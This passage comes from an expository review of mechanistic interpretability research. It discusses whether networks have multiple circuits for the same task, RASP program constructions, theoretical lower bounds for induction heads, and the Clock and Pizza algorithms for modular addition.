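Chen and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect many circuits. If each edge adds a fixed amount to the logits regardless of the other edges, then sets of edges with none in common can have the same effect. For example, if four edges add 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the right name's lead, the first and last together add 5, and so do the middle two.

The number of possible circuits in a large model grows much faster than the number of edges. If there are more circuits than distinguishable outputs, some circuits must produce nearly the same output, and with enough circuits, some pair with nearly the same output will share very few edges. A small difference in their logits doesn't change the answer if the correct name leads by a wide enough margin.

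The proof depends on strong assumptions. It omits layer normalisation and treats the edges' effects as approximately additive around the full model's normal state, which is doubtful for circuits that leave out 96% of the edges. The counting step shows only that two circuits agree with each other, and two useless circuits could also agree. Their agreement with the full model comes from a separate assumption that the pruned circuits' logits stay close to the model's.

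Even the counting step works only for small sets of prompts. In the proof's simplified graph, GPT-2 small has 12 × 13 = 156 removable edges, so it has fewer than 2¹⁵⁶ circuits of any one size. The proof's bound on the number of distinguishable outputs is at least 2ᴰ, where D is the number of prompts times the number of logits per prompt. With 78 prompts and logits for two names per prompt, D is 156, so the count no longer guarantees a match. The argument makes it plausible that several circuits exist, but it doesn't explain the particular circuits the searches found.

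### Different circuits that work in the same places

Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, also found many circuits but interpreted them differently. (Jingcheng Niu worked on both papers.) Their task tests the kind of copying that induction heads do. The model reads five random tokens, a target token, ten other tokens and then the first five again, and has to predict the target. The five conditions, four frequency bands and a mixed control, differed only in how common the tokens were in the training data. Each condition had three separate sets of prompts. Running ACDC on each set in five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, gave 75 circuits.

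The frequency band made little difference to the overlap. In the largest model, circuits from different bands overlapped by 36.6% on average, and circuits from the same band by 38.5%. So most of the variation appeared even when only the sample of tokens changed.

Makou and colleagues tested whether edges found in only one condition mattered specifically to that condition's band by adding them to the edges found in all five conditions. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on the band the added edges came from and by 73 points on the others. Across the five models, the gain on other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on the edges' own band. In the largest model, the edges found in all five conditions recovered only 14% of the full circuits' accuracy. But in every model above 70 million parameters, the edges found in at least three conditions recovered at least 99%.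 The searches seem to have selected different edges from a largely shared set.

Whole circuits did not always transfer as well. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands were 92% accurate on the more common tokens, while circuits from the more common bands were only 72% accurate on the rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this to the larger size of the rare-token circuits. On a second task, subject–verb agreement, the size difference disappeared and band-specific edges again transferred well (94% to 99%).

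The team also used interchange interventions, replacing the residual stream at the final position with one from a different band. In the four larger models, the output changed to match the source in at least 94% of cases. These figures come from the layer where patching worked best, which was in the last fifth of every network. By then the stream may already contain the finished answer. The result shows that the bands represent the answer in the same way, but they could still use different mechanisms to compute it.

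Source-level evaluation, a common way of evaluating circuits, makes these differences easy to miss. It keeps all the outgoing edges of any component that has at least one edge in the circuit, while edge-level evaluation keeps only the edges the search selected. For the edges found in all five conditions, source-level accuracy was higher than edge-level accuracy by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 points in the largest. Chen and colleagues' two IOI circuits each include about 70% of GPT-2 small's components, so source-level evaluation would restore much of the same model for both.

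### A control with two known mechanisms

High transfer would mean little if the tests could not detect differences, so Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. After one cue, the model had to copy a token from earlier in the prompt; after the other, it had to ignore the prompt and answer from a table memorized during training. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, disabling the attention heads in the layers after the first damaged the copying but not the memorized answers, and disabling the MLPs in the same layers had the opposite effect.

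The same extraction and transfer tests detected two mechanisms in all six models. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 79% and transferred almost perfectly. Circuits for different rules overlapped by 21%, compared with the 14% expected from their sizes alone. The edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

This control shows that the tests can detect two mechanisms that serve different inputs, but Chen and colleagues claim that several mechanisms serve the same input. If a Pythia model had two complete copying routes, each able to handle every token, a circuit for either route would work on every frequency band, and transfer would be as high as with a single mechanism. Makou and colleagues acknowledge that their results are also compatible with several independent pathways, so their evidence does not establish the "one mechanism" in their title.

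### Did the search build the circuit?

A learned mask might also create a mechanism that the full model doesn't use. There are more than 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ ways to choose 1,000 edges from 32,500, and gradient descent searches for a choice that performs the task. This amounts to a kind of training, even though the weights never change. The components also receive different inputs when the circuit runs alone, so they may compute something different than they do in the intact model.

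The three-edge circuit may be an example. Its one attention head receives no input to its queries or keys, so every token has the same key and the head attends to all tokens equally. Its output averages over the sentence, counting the repeated name twice and the other name once. The head is one of Wang and colleagues' negative name movers, so it would lower the repeated name's logit more than the other name's, leaving the correct name ahead. Nobody has tested this explanation, but if it is correct, the circuit solves IOI by counting names, using a head that normally attends to particular names.

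Chen and colleagues say that their circuits, unlike backup heads, are already active when the model runs normally. The individual edges are active, since nothing has removed them. But the accuracy figures come from runs in which every other edge was set to zero, so they don't show that the intact model uses each circuit as a unit. The model's low accuracy without a circuit is better evidence that the circuit's edges matter, although the search also selected them to produce this result.

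One control for this problem is to repeat the search on a network with random weights. If the search still finds a working circuit, its success comes from the search method rather than anything the model learned. *Break It Down* (2023), which uses masks to look for subnetworks that perform parts of a task, included such a control for this reason. Chen and colleagues don't report one for their IOI circuits, so it is unclear how much their search could achieve without a trained model.

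Mask optimization can't fully explain why there are multiple circuits, because ACDC's circuits also varied when only the order of testing changed. But the two papers' main circuits may differ in kind. Makou and colleagues extracted theirs with corrupted values in the other edges and did not repeat the study with learned masks. When they later replaced those corrupted values with zeros, copying accuracy in the three largest models fell almost to chance. Most of Chen and colleagues' circuits had to work with zeros in the other edges.

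### Tests that could separate the two readings

A search can return the same circuit each time because it is biased toward certain edges, even if other circuits would also work. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models represent the difference between living and non-living things, repeated its search with three seeds and different examples, and the circuits overlapped by 80% to 100%. This overlap is reassuring about the method, but testing whether another circuit would also work requires a search that avoids the first, such as Chen and colleagues' search with the overlap penalty.

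A more direct test is to remove the edges unique to each circuit from the intact model, first separately and then together. Circuit A has 1,062 edges that B lacks, and B has 1,193 that A lacks. If the circuits are independent routes, the model should still perform the task after losing either set, but fail after losing both. If it fails after losing only A's edges, the model cannot rely on B alone. If it still performs the task after losing both sets, neither is necessary, and a third route may exist. Makou and colleagues likewise say that only targeted ablation of several circuits would give specific evidence of independent pathways.

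The existing results suggest that the circuits are not completely independent. When Chen and colleagues removed all of A, including the 96 shared edges, accuracy fell to 46%, slightly worse than guessing between the two names. The rest of B was still in place but couldn't do the task. It may have needed the shared edges, or other parts of the model may have interfered with it. Similarly, Makou and colleagues found that removing any one of their 75 circuits for copying reduced accuracy to below 0.5%, even though other circuits with many different edges also worked.

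Two independent routes could still follow the same algorithm, which would make them two mechanisms at the level of components but one at the level of the algorithm. Interchange interventions on the signal for which name is repeated could test this, first in A and B separately and then in the intact model. Yavuz's disjoint sets of neurons are a reason to test more than changes in the output, since disrupting either of two sets of components can break an answer even if the sets can't each produce it.

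Even if two circuits passed all these tests, they would not by themselves show that GPT-2 small's architecture could do IOI with other weights. In the small XOR networks, setting a single weight to zero removes a connection, but an edge in a transformer does not correspond to a single weight. Components share the residual stream, so one can ignore another's contribution only if its weights separate that contribution from the rest. To turn circuit A into an ordinary transformer, someone would have to find new weights that separate out the unwanted signals.

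## Showing an alternative by construction and excluding one by proof

Writing down one set of weights that does a task in a different way shows that the architecture can do it that way. A mathematical proof can also rule out a mechanism for every possible setting of the weights. These results are more certain than most experimental results, but they concern what an architecture can express, and applying them to a particular trained model takes further evidence.

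### Compiling a program into a transformer

Choosing a transformer's weights by hand is laborious. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, introduced a programming language for the purpose, RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language), whose operations correspond to a transformer's parts:

- Select compares every pair of positions and marks which positions each one should look at, like a head's attention weights.
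- Aggregate averages a value over the selected positions, like a head's output.
- Elementwise operations, such as arithmetic, act on each position separately, like an MLP.

One of their examples calculates what fraction of the input tokens are "a":

```
select_all = select(1, 1, ==)
frac_as = aggregate(select_all, 1 if tokens == "a" else 0)
```

Since 1 always equals 1, every position selects every position. For the input §aba, where § marks the start, the values are 0, 1, 0 and 1, which average 0.5.

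The same operations allow a different solution, which counts the a's, counts all the tokens and then divides:

```
a_or_start = select(tokens, "a", ==) or select(indices, 0, ==)
num_as = 1 / aggregate(a_or_start, 1 if indices == 0 else 0) - 1
length = 1 / aggregate(select_all, 1 if indices == 0 else 0)
frac_as = num_as / length
```

On §aba, the first selector selects the start marker and the two a's. Only the marker has the value 1, so the average is 1/3. Its reciprocal is 3, and subtracting 1 for the marker gives the number of a's, 2. The other average, over all four tokens, is 1/4, which gives a length of 4. The answer is again 2/4, or 0.5.

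The averaging program needs one attention head. The division program needs two, which can be in the same layer, followed by an MLP that does the arithmetic. An architecture with two such heads and an MLP after them can run either program, because the averaging program can leave the second head and the MLP unused.

The programs agree on every input that begins with the marker, but they find the a's in different places. The averaging program attends to everything and records in the values which tokens are a's. In the division program, the attention weights pick out the a's, and the values only mark the start. Interventions can therefore tell them apart. Suppose we run each program on §aba but take either the attention weights or the values from a run on §abb:

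| | Averaging program | Division program |
|---|---|---|
| Normal run on §aba | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Attention weights from §abb | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Values from §abb | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Weiss and colleagues' compiler calculates how many layers and heads a program needs. *Tracr* (2023) describes a compiler that also produces the weights. Researchers can use the resulting networks to test interpretability tools, since they already know what each network computes.

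Two programs can agree on some inputs and differ on others. *TracrBench* (2024), a collection of RASP programs, includes two for sorting. One moves each item to the position that matches the number of smaller items, so tied items go to the same place. The other breaks ties by adding to each item a small amount that grows with its position. If the task never includes ties, both programs are correct.

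### Different weights, same steps

As with the XOR counting network, swapping hidden units or rescaling a unit's weights leaves the steps of a computation unchanged. Take a network with two hidden units:

f(x) = 2 relu(x) − 3 relu(x − 2)

At x = 3, the original, a version with the units swapped and a version with the second unit rescaled (using relu(10z) = 10 relu(z)) give:

| Network | Hidden units | Output | Output without the subtracting unit |
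|---|---|---|---|
| 2 relu(x) − 3 relu(x − 2) | 3 and 1 | 6 − 3 = 3 | 6 |
| −3 relu(x − 2) + 2 relu(x) | 1 and 3 | −3 + 6 = 3 | 6 |
| 2 relu(x) − 0.3 relu(10x − 20) | 3 and 10 | 6 − 3 = 3 | 6 |

Each unit has a counterpart in the other versions, and removing a unit has the same effect as removing its counterpart. The averaging and division programs have no such correspondence, so they count as substantive alternatives at this level of description.

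The number of trivial variants grows quickly with layer width. A layer of d hidden units has d! orderings and d independent scaling factors (*Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, 2026), so ten units have 3,628,800 orderings. Reordering the units leaves the network's output unchanged with any activation function, while this kind of scaling depends on ReLU.

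Redundant units are harder to classify. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) describes adding a copy of a unit and halving the output weights of both, or adding a unit whose output weight is zero. Neither change affects the function. But if we duplicate the first unit in the example, removing one copy lowers the output at x = 3 by 3, whereas removing the original unit lowered it by 6. The steps are the same, but an ablation study would produce different estimates of how much each unit matters.

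According to *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019), some networks of every architecture have only two kinds of symmetry, reordering and scaling, though other networks have more. If a network has only these two, any network of the same architecture that computes the same function on all real-valued inputs is a trivial variant of it. A substantive alternative with that architecture must therefore give a different output on some input outside the task, as the two XOR networks do.

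### A lower bound for one-layer transformers

A construction shows that a mechanism is possible, but it can't show that every successful network needs it. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved a result of this stronger kind. In their version of the task, the network must output, for each token, whatever followed the most recent earlier occurrence of that token, or a special symbol if there was none. Let n be the length of the input, h the number of heads, m the length of the vectors and p the number of bits of precision. If a one-layer transformer solves the task for inputs made of three symbols, then

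h × m × p ≥ (n − 1) / 2C

where C is a fixed constant. With two layers, h and m can stay constant while p grows only with the logarithm of n. An input 1,000 times longer therefore makes the one-layer bound about 1,000 times larger, while the two-layer solution needs only a little more precision.

The proof uses a game in which Alice has k bits and Bob has a number i. Alice sends Bob one message, and Bob must then name her ith bit. Since Alice doesn't know i, her message has to let Bob recover any of the bits, which takes at least k bits. With a shorter message, two different strings would have to share one message, and Bob would be wrong about some bit on which they differ. A one-layer transformer that solves the induction task would give Alice and Bob a way to play:

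1. They build an input together. Alice's bits fill every second position. Bob puts a "?" before the bit he wants and a 0 before each of the others, and a final "?" ends the input. If Alice has 1, 0, 1, 1 and Bob wants the third bit, the input is 0 1 0 0 ? 1 0 1 ?.
2. At the final "?", the transformer outputs what followed the earlier "?". That is the bit Bob wants.
3. Each head's output at the final position is a weighted average. The value and the unnormalized weight at each position depend only on that position, its token and the final "?", so Alice can calculate her positions' contribution without knowing Bob's tokens.
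4. For each head, Alice sends the average over her positions and their total weight. Bob adds his own part and completes the calculation.

Alice's message has at most C × h × m × p bits and must have at least k = (n − 1)/2, so C × h × m × p ≥ (n − 1)/2. The argument fails for two layers because the first layer can copy information about each token to the next position. Alice's positions then depend on Bob's tokens, and she can no longer calculate the contribution of her positions alone.

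The theorem shows that no one-layer transformer that is small relative to the input can solve the whole task. A transformer below the size limit therefore needs more than one layer to solve it, whatever the data, optimizer or seed. Training runs could not establish this as firmly, however many were done.

The theorem doesn't determine which multi-layer solution a network uses. It could use a previous-token head followed by an induction head, or Elhage and colleagues' method of doing arithmetic on positions. *How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) proves that two layers with one head each and no MLPs are enough for the basic task. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) notes that the task has several variants, each with a slightly different solution. In a harder version, the network has to match the last several tokens instead of one. Researchers already knew that three layers with one head each could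 do this, and *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) shows that two layers are enough.

### Do harder tasks leave fewer solutions?

For most tasks, nobody has a theorem like this. In *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, Cao and Yamins (2021) offer a more general argument, the contravariance principle, to explain why networks trained only to classify photographs predict the activity of neurons in the primate visual cortex. They argue that hard tasks have fewer solutions than easy ones, so two systems that solve the same hard task are likely to resemble each other.

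They define task A as harder than task B if every solution to A also solves B. In their example, far more kinds of network could tell two simple shapes apart on a grey background than could sort real photographs into 1,000 categories. They conclude that researchers should start with realistic, difficult tasks, because a simplified task may have many different solutions. This is a problem for much interpretability research. The two solutions that Adhikari found for a toy version of indirect object identification may exist partly because the toy version is so easy.

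Cao and Yamins call the principle a tautology and their strategy a heuristic. Their definition also covers fewer cases than their example suggests. A network that sorts photographs does not automatically solve the shape task, so by their definition neither task is harder than the other.

Having fewer solutions also doesn't make the remaining ones more alike. *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy* (2026) argues that what matters is how much the solutions differ, and that a few very different ones can be more varied than many near-copies. Suppose the solutions to an easy task lie at the points 1 to 10 on a line, and a harder task rules out all but 1 and 10. The average distance between two solutions rises from about 3.7 to 9.

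Similarity can also have causes other than the task. Cao and Yamins acknowledge that evolution may have produced only one solution by historical accident, or because development made the others inaccessible. In neural networks, the training procedure could likewise favour one solution to an easy task.

Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, tested the principle that harder tasks reduce the variety of solutions. They trained 3,400 recurrent networks on four tasks, which included remembering the latest signal on several channels and tracking a position from speed and direction. When the team made the tasks harder by adding channels, networks with different initial weights became more alike in how their activity changed over time, but their weights became less alike, even after the team allowed for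 reordered units. Whether harder tasks reduce variety therefore depends on whether we compare the networks' dynamics or their weights.

Larger networks were more alike in both dynamics and weights. This is hard to explain by the number of available solutions, because a larger network can express everything a smaller one can by leaving some units unused. More likely, training favours certain solutions, and does so more consistently in large networks. Cao and Yamins had suggested the opposite approach, restricting a network's size as another way to constrain its solutions.

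Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, turned the principle into theorems. They measure a task's difficulty by the smallest number of units in a layer whose non-linear behaviour any good solution must use. Suppose this number is 80 in a layer of 100 units. Suppose also that linear maps (plus a constant) convert one network's activations into another's, both in this layer and in the next. Under the theorem's conditions, at least 80 of the first network's units in this layer must then each match a single unit in the second, apart from order and scale. In another theorem, they start with networks that match in this linear sense at the last layer compared and work backwards through the earlier layers.

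The backward theorem requires minimal networks, roughly those in which no layer has redundant units. It can also fail for a set of weights so small that randomly chosen weights would almost never fall in it. But training doesn't choose weights at random, and Yamins and Nayebi say its effect on these exceptions needs more study. They expect real networks to use a moderate or high share of their units, since larger language models continue to improve, but they have not measured this. The backup heads in GPT-2 small are one reason to doubt that language models have no redundancy.

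### Applying a theorem to a trained model

A theorem applies to a trained model only if the model meets its conditions. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, so the one-layer bound doesn't cover it. The bound wouldn't exclude even a one-layer model of the same width. With 12 heads, 64 numbers per head and 16 bits per number, h × m × p is 12,288, far more than the roughly 511 bits Alice would have to send for GPT-2's maximum input of 1,024 tokens. Such a model might still be unable to do the task, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

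The model also has to do the task as the theorem defines it. Sanford and colleagues require the right output on every sequence, while a language model can lower its loss with a method that works only some of the time. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) describes a two-layer model whose first-layer heads directly helped reduce the loss early in training. By the end, removing their direct contribution to the output lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, to 99.98%. The one-layer bound does not rule out useful partial strategies like the one those heads provided early in training.

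Constructions have a similar limit. A RASP program for indirect object identification would show that some transformer can do the task that way, but GPT-2 small must also predict ordinary text. Claiming that GPT-2 small could have used the program without losing other abilities would require weights that do both in an architecture of its size. Weiss and colleagues don't expect anyone to write a strong language model in RASP, and *Tracr* considers compiling a full language model unlikely.

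If several solutions meet all these conditions, a researcher still has to look inside the model to find out which one it uses. For the fraction task, this could be done by exchanging the attention weights and the values separately, as in the table above.

### Solutions that training may not find

Weiss and colleagues also trained transformers on tasks for which they had written RASP programs. One task was to count, for each token, how many different tokens appear equally often in the input. A two-layer transformer reached 99.9% accuracy with attention patterns like those of the program, but the team had added a loss term that rewarded this match. They report that transformers find the RASP solution only occasionally with ordinary training. For reversing a string, the trained model's attention only partly matched the program's, according to *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability*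 (2024).

In simple cases one can prove that training will miss a solution. Take a hidden relu unit with input weight w, bias b and output weight v. Scaling w and b up and v down leaves the loss unchanged, so the gradient never pushes in that direction. It follows that if training takes extremely small steps and uses no weight decay, the quantity

v² − w² − b²

stays constant. If it starts above zero, v can never reach zero and so can never change sign. Now try to learn f(x) = 2 relu(x) − 3 relu(x − 2) with two such units. The function needs one positive and one negative output weight. If each initial sign is equally likely, half of all seeds start with two equal signs and can never reach the solution, although the architecture can express it. *Topological obstruction to the training of shallow ReLU neural networks* (2024) studies barriers of this kind. Practical training takes larger steps,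 which can carry a weight across zero.

Changing the training procedure can lead networks to different solutions. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) trains networks one after another and penalizes each one when a linear map can predict its activity from that of earlier networks. The usual solutions to the tasks store information in stable or slowly changing patterns of activity. The new networks tended to store it in patterns that changed over time, and they sometimes did better in difficult conditions outside the training data. The architecture could already express these solutions, but training reached them only with the penalty.

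## Modular addition learned by different algorithms

Networks can learn different solutions to the same task even when nobody penalizes the usual one, and the best-studied apparent example is modular addition. Addition modulo 12 means adding two whole numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 12, as on a clock, where three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. Although the task has few possible inputs and its mathematics is well understood, researchers disagree about whether the networks that learn it use two algorithms or one.

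### The Clock algorithm

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, gave the name "Clock" to an algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had found in a small transformer. The network first places each number on a circle. If p is the modulus and w = 2πk/p for some whole number k, the vector for the number a is

E(a) = (cos wa, sin wa)

With p = 12 and k = 1, w is 30 degrees and the numbers sit where they do on an ordinary clock. The network then adds the two angles, using the identities

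cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb

sin w(a + b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb

For each possible answer c, it multiplies these two values by cos wc and sin wc and adds the products, which gives

Clock logit for c = cos w(a + b − c)

The logit is 1, its highest possible value, when c is the right answer.

The identities require the network to multiply a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b. An MLP layer is poorly suited to this because it only scales, adds and applies ReLU. Attention is better suited because it multiplies value vectors by weights that depend on the input.

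### The Pizza algorithm

The Pizza algorithm uses the same circle but averages the two vectors:

(E(a) + E(b)) / 2 = cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The average of the two numbers' positions lies on or inside the circle. The averages for all pairs with the same answer fall on one line through the centre, which runs down the middle of two opposite pizza slices. For example, 4 + 4 and 10 + 10 both give 8 modulo 12. The average for 4 + 4 is at 4 o'clock and the average for 10 + 10 is at 10 o'clock, at the other end of the same line.

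The network has to treat both ends of the line alike, and it can do so with absolute values, which need only relu because |x| = relu(x) + relu(−x). It also has to turn half of the sum, the angle in the formula above, into the whole sum. One way to do this relies on the approximation

|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t

which is never off by more than about 0.17. Setting t to w(a + b)/2 gives an approximate cosine of the whole sum, and a similar combination gives the sine. The result is

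Pizza logit for c ≈ |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos w(a + b − c)

So the Pizza logit is the Clock logit multiplied by a factor that depends on the difference between the inputs. The next table shows how this factor changes the logit for four sums that all equal 8 modulo 12.

| Sum | a − b | Clock: 8 | Clock: 7 or 9 | Pizza: 8 | Pizza: 7 or 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 + 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.87 | 1 | 0.87 |
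| 5 + 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| 6 + 2 | 4 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| 7 + 1 | 6 | 1 | 0.87 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, 7 and 1 are opposite each other, so their average is the centre of the circle. The average of 8 and 2 is also the centre, although their sum is 10 rather than 8, so a single Pizza circle gives the same result for both sums. If the modulus is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but pairs that are nearly opposite remain difficult. Networks handle these pairs by using several circles with different values of k, since two numbers that are opposite on one circle can be close together on another.

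### Two networks that add modulo 59

Zhong and colleagues trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 59, using 80% of the 3,481 possible pairs. One network had ordinary attention. In the other, they fixed all the attention weights at the same value, so the attention layer could add the two embeddings but not multiply them. Both networks arranged the numbers in circles.

The team compared the networks with two measures. Gradient symmetry measures how similarly a logit responds to small changes in E(a) and E(b). It should be close to 100% for Pizza, which uses only the sum of the two vectors, and lower for Clock, where the response to one vector depends on the other. Distance irrelevance is the variation in the correct answer's logit among pairs with the same difference, divided by its variation among all pairs. A value near 0 means that the difference almost determines the logit, as in Pizza.

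| | Constant attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetry | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |

The high gradient symmetry is weaker evidence for Pizza than it looks. A layer with constant attention passes on little except the sum of the embeddings, so nearly any algorithm in this network would respond to both embeddings in the same way. The measure can help rule out Clock, but other evidence is needed to show that the network uses Pizza.

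When all but one circle were removed from the constant-attention network's embeddings, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula. The network then got 32.8% of the sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular differences between a and b, as the Pizza algorithm predicts. The accuracy of the ordinary-attention network did not depend on this difference.

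### Changing attention and width

Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks between these two extremes by mixing learned and constant attention:

attention used = α × learned attention + (1 − α) × constant attention

Zhong and colleagues drew α at random for each run, and in a second experiment they also varied the network's width from 32 to 512. Among networks with circular embeddings, Pizza dominated at low α and Clock at high α, with a sharp boundary between them. The boundary was at a higher α in wider networks. They suggest this is because widening a network makes its linear layers more capable but helps attention less, since attention weights remain single numbers.

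These experiments vary the architecture along with the seed, so they mostly show that the mechanism depends on the architecture. There is less evidence that both mechanisms appear when only the seed changes. At a width of 1,024 with fully ordinary attention, Zhong and colleagues obtained a Pizza network "after several tries", with a gradient symmetry of 99.5% and a distance irrelevance of 0.156. So ordinary attention doesn't always produce a Clock network, but "several tries" is too vague to estimate how often it does.

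The boundary also applies to only a minority of the networks. Embeddings were circular in 34% of the one-layer networks and in 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. The other networks arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left most of the analysis of these networks to future work.

It also matters when training stops. In one network with ordinary attention, a Pizza-like pattern appeared early and gradually faded as training continued.

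### A Pizza circuit with Clock-like outputs

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, examined 151 networks with constant attention that differed only in their seeds. They wanted to know how the MLP turns half of the sum into the whole sum. In the network they studied most closely, each neuron has a preferred angle φ, and its output weights have an angle of almost exactly 2φ. The angles are spread fairly evenly around the circle, so adding up the neurons' outputs approximates the integral

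∫ relu(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) × cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos w(a + b − c)

taken over one full turn. Each neuron contributes one rectangle to the area under a curve. The network's sum differed from the true integral by only 3% to 5%.

Most of the other networks showed at least part of this pattern. In 100 of the 151, every neuron's input and output had the same main frequency (the k of its circle). In another 27, the two frequencies differed in fewer than 10 of the 512 neurons. The remaining 24 fit the pattern less well, but this doesn't show that they used a different algorithm.

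Yip and colleagues also found that, in the network they studied closely, the Clock formula explained the full logits better than the Pizza formula, with an R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.98 compared with 0.86. But the Pizza formula better explained the part of the logits that comes from taking absolute values, with an R² of 0.99 compared with 0.85.

The difference comes from weaker signals in the same neurons at twice the main frequency. They add a term to the logits that is proportional to

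−cos w(a − b) × cos w(a + b − c)

For 7 + 1 modulo 12, the first factor is −cos 180° = 1, so this term raises the right answer's logit where Pizza has no signal. If the term had a weight of, say, 0.4, the right answer's logit for the four sums in the earlier table would change from 1, 0.87, 0.50 and 0 to 0.60, 0.67, 0.70 and 0.40. The logit would depend much less on the difference between the inputs, as in Clock.

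Zhong and colleagues found additional circles in their Pizza network, which they called "accompanying pizzas", that produce the same formula. Removing them from the trained network lowered its accuracy only from 100% to 99.7%. Keeping one main circle at a time also removes this correction, which helps explain why the Pizza formula fitted so well in their experiment. A network can therefore use a Pizza circuit and still have outputs close to Clock's, so classifying it by its logits alone is risky.

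### An approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that Clock and Pizza are two implementations of the same abstract algorithm. They base this algorithm on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which allows one modular sum to be split into several smaller ones. For example, a number's remainders modulo 3 and modulo 4 determine its remainder modulo 12. If the remainder modulo 3 is 2, the number modulo 12 is 2, 5, 8 or 11. If the remainder modulo 4 is 0, it is 0, 4 or 8. Only 8 is in both of these sets, which are called cosets.

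The theorem doesn't help directly with a prime modulus such as 59, which can't be split in this way. McCracken and colleagues therefore introduce approximate cosets. Suppose the modulus is 66, a neuron's input follows the wave cos(2π × 11a/66), and the neuron is active when the wave is positive. The wave repeats every six numbers, so the neuron responds identically to 0, 6, 12 and so on, which form an exact coset. With a modulus of 67, the wave cos(2π × 11a/67) doesn't quite repeat after six numbers, but each step of six shifts it by only about 5 degrees. The neuron's responses to 0, 6 and 12 are nearly the same, so these numbers belong to an approximate coset.

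One frequency leaves many candidates for the answer, but several together narrow them down. At the right answer all the waves peak, while at a wrong answer they usually disagree and partly cancel. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of frequencies needed for a given margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. If the network picks m frequencies at random out of those available for modulus n, the right answer leads every wrong one by more than δm with probability at least ρ, provided that

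m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

By this formula, a 95% chance of a lead greater than 0.1m requires six frequencies when n = 59 and nine when the modulus is 100 times larger.

They support their account with experiments on MLPs and transformers of one to four layers, including Zhong and colleagues' Clock and Pizza architectures:

- In the first layer, a single frequency described most neurons well, with one wave for each input. Replacing the neurons with fitted waves left accuracy unchanged under a wide range of training settings.
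- The number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus.
- With a modulus of 66, all the architectures favoured frequencies that produce exact cosets.

The waves are strong evidence of a common pattern but weaker evidence that networks use the Chinese Remainder Theorem in particular. Any such wave is positive over half its cycle, so a neuron that follows one will always be active on what McCracken and colleagues call an approximate coset. The preference for exact cosets is better evidence of the theorem's use, because waves alone don't require it. But the team also reports that networks often learned only one frequency that divides the modulus, alongside others that don't.

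McCracken and colleagues' theorem uses the Clock formula for each frequency's contribution to the logits, without Pizza's extra factor. Yip and colleagues' results suggest that this is a reasonable approximation for the full logits of one Pizza network, but the formula leaves out the step where Clock and Pizza differ. McCracken and colleagues accept this omission because they describe an abstract algorithm as a template that very different circuits can implement.

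Some successful networks don't fully fit the template. Earlier work found that MLPs with one hidden layer and no learned embeddings use all of the roughly n/2 available frequencies (29 for n = 59). McCracken and colleagues show that adding either learned embeddings or a second hidden layer reduces this number to a handful, but they don't know why.

### Discs and tori

*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) goes further. It denies that Clock arises naturally and argues that networks with ordinary and constant attention compute in nearly the same way. This isn't independent support for the Chinese Remainder account, since the whole team behind that account also worked on this paper.

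Their argument starts from the finding that a neuron in the first MLP layer receives one wave for each input:

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ)

If φ and ψ are equal in every neuron, the inputs to all the neurons of one frequency depend on only two numbers, cos wa + cos wb and sin wa + sin wb. These are twice the coordinates of Pizza's average, and they fill a disc. If φ and ψ are unrelated, the inputs depend on four numbers, the sine and cosine of each angle, which trace a torus. Neither case produces Clock's cos w(a + b) at this stage.

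In experiments, networks that add the two embeddings directly had discs, as did both kinds of transformer. Networks that place the embeddings side by side had tori. The team also tested a Clock network published by Zhong and colleagues. For one group of its neurons, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variance in the inputs, and the inputs formed a disc in those dimensions.

They then recorded which pair of numbers most strongly activated each neuron in hundreds of networks, and compared the distributions of these pairs. By a standard distance measure, the two kinds of transformer were about 0.03 apart, and each was 0.17 to 0.20 from the networks with side-by-side embeddings.

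These results seriously challenge the idea that ordinary attention carries out most of the multiplication, but they don't show that the two kinds of transformer are the same in every respect. When the team repeated Zhong and colleagues' gradient test on all 205,379 combinations of inputs and outputs, the two kinds were about 0.78 apart on the same type of distance measure. Networks with ordinary attention varied widely on the test, and some overlapped with those with constant attention.

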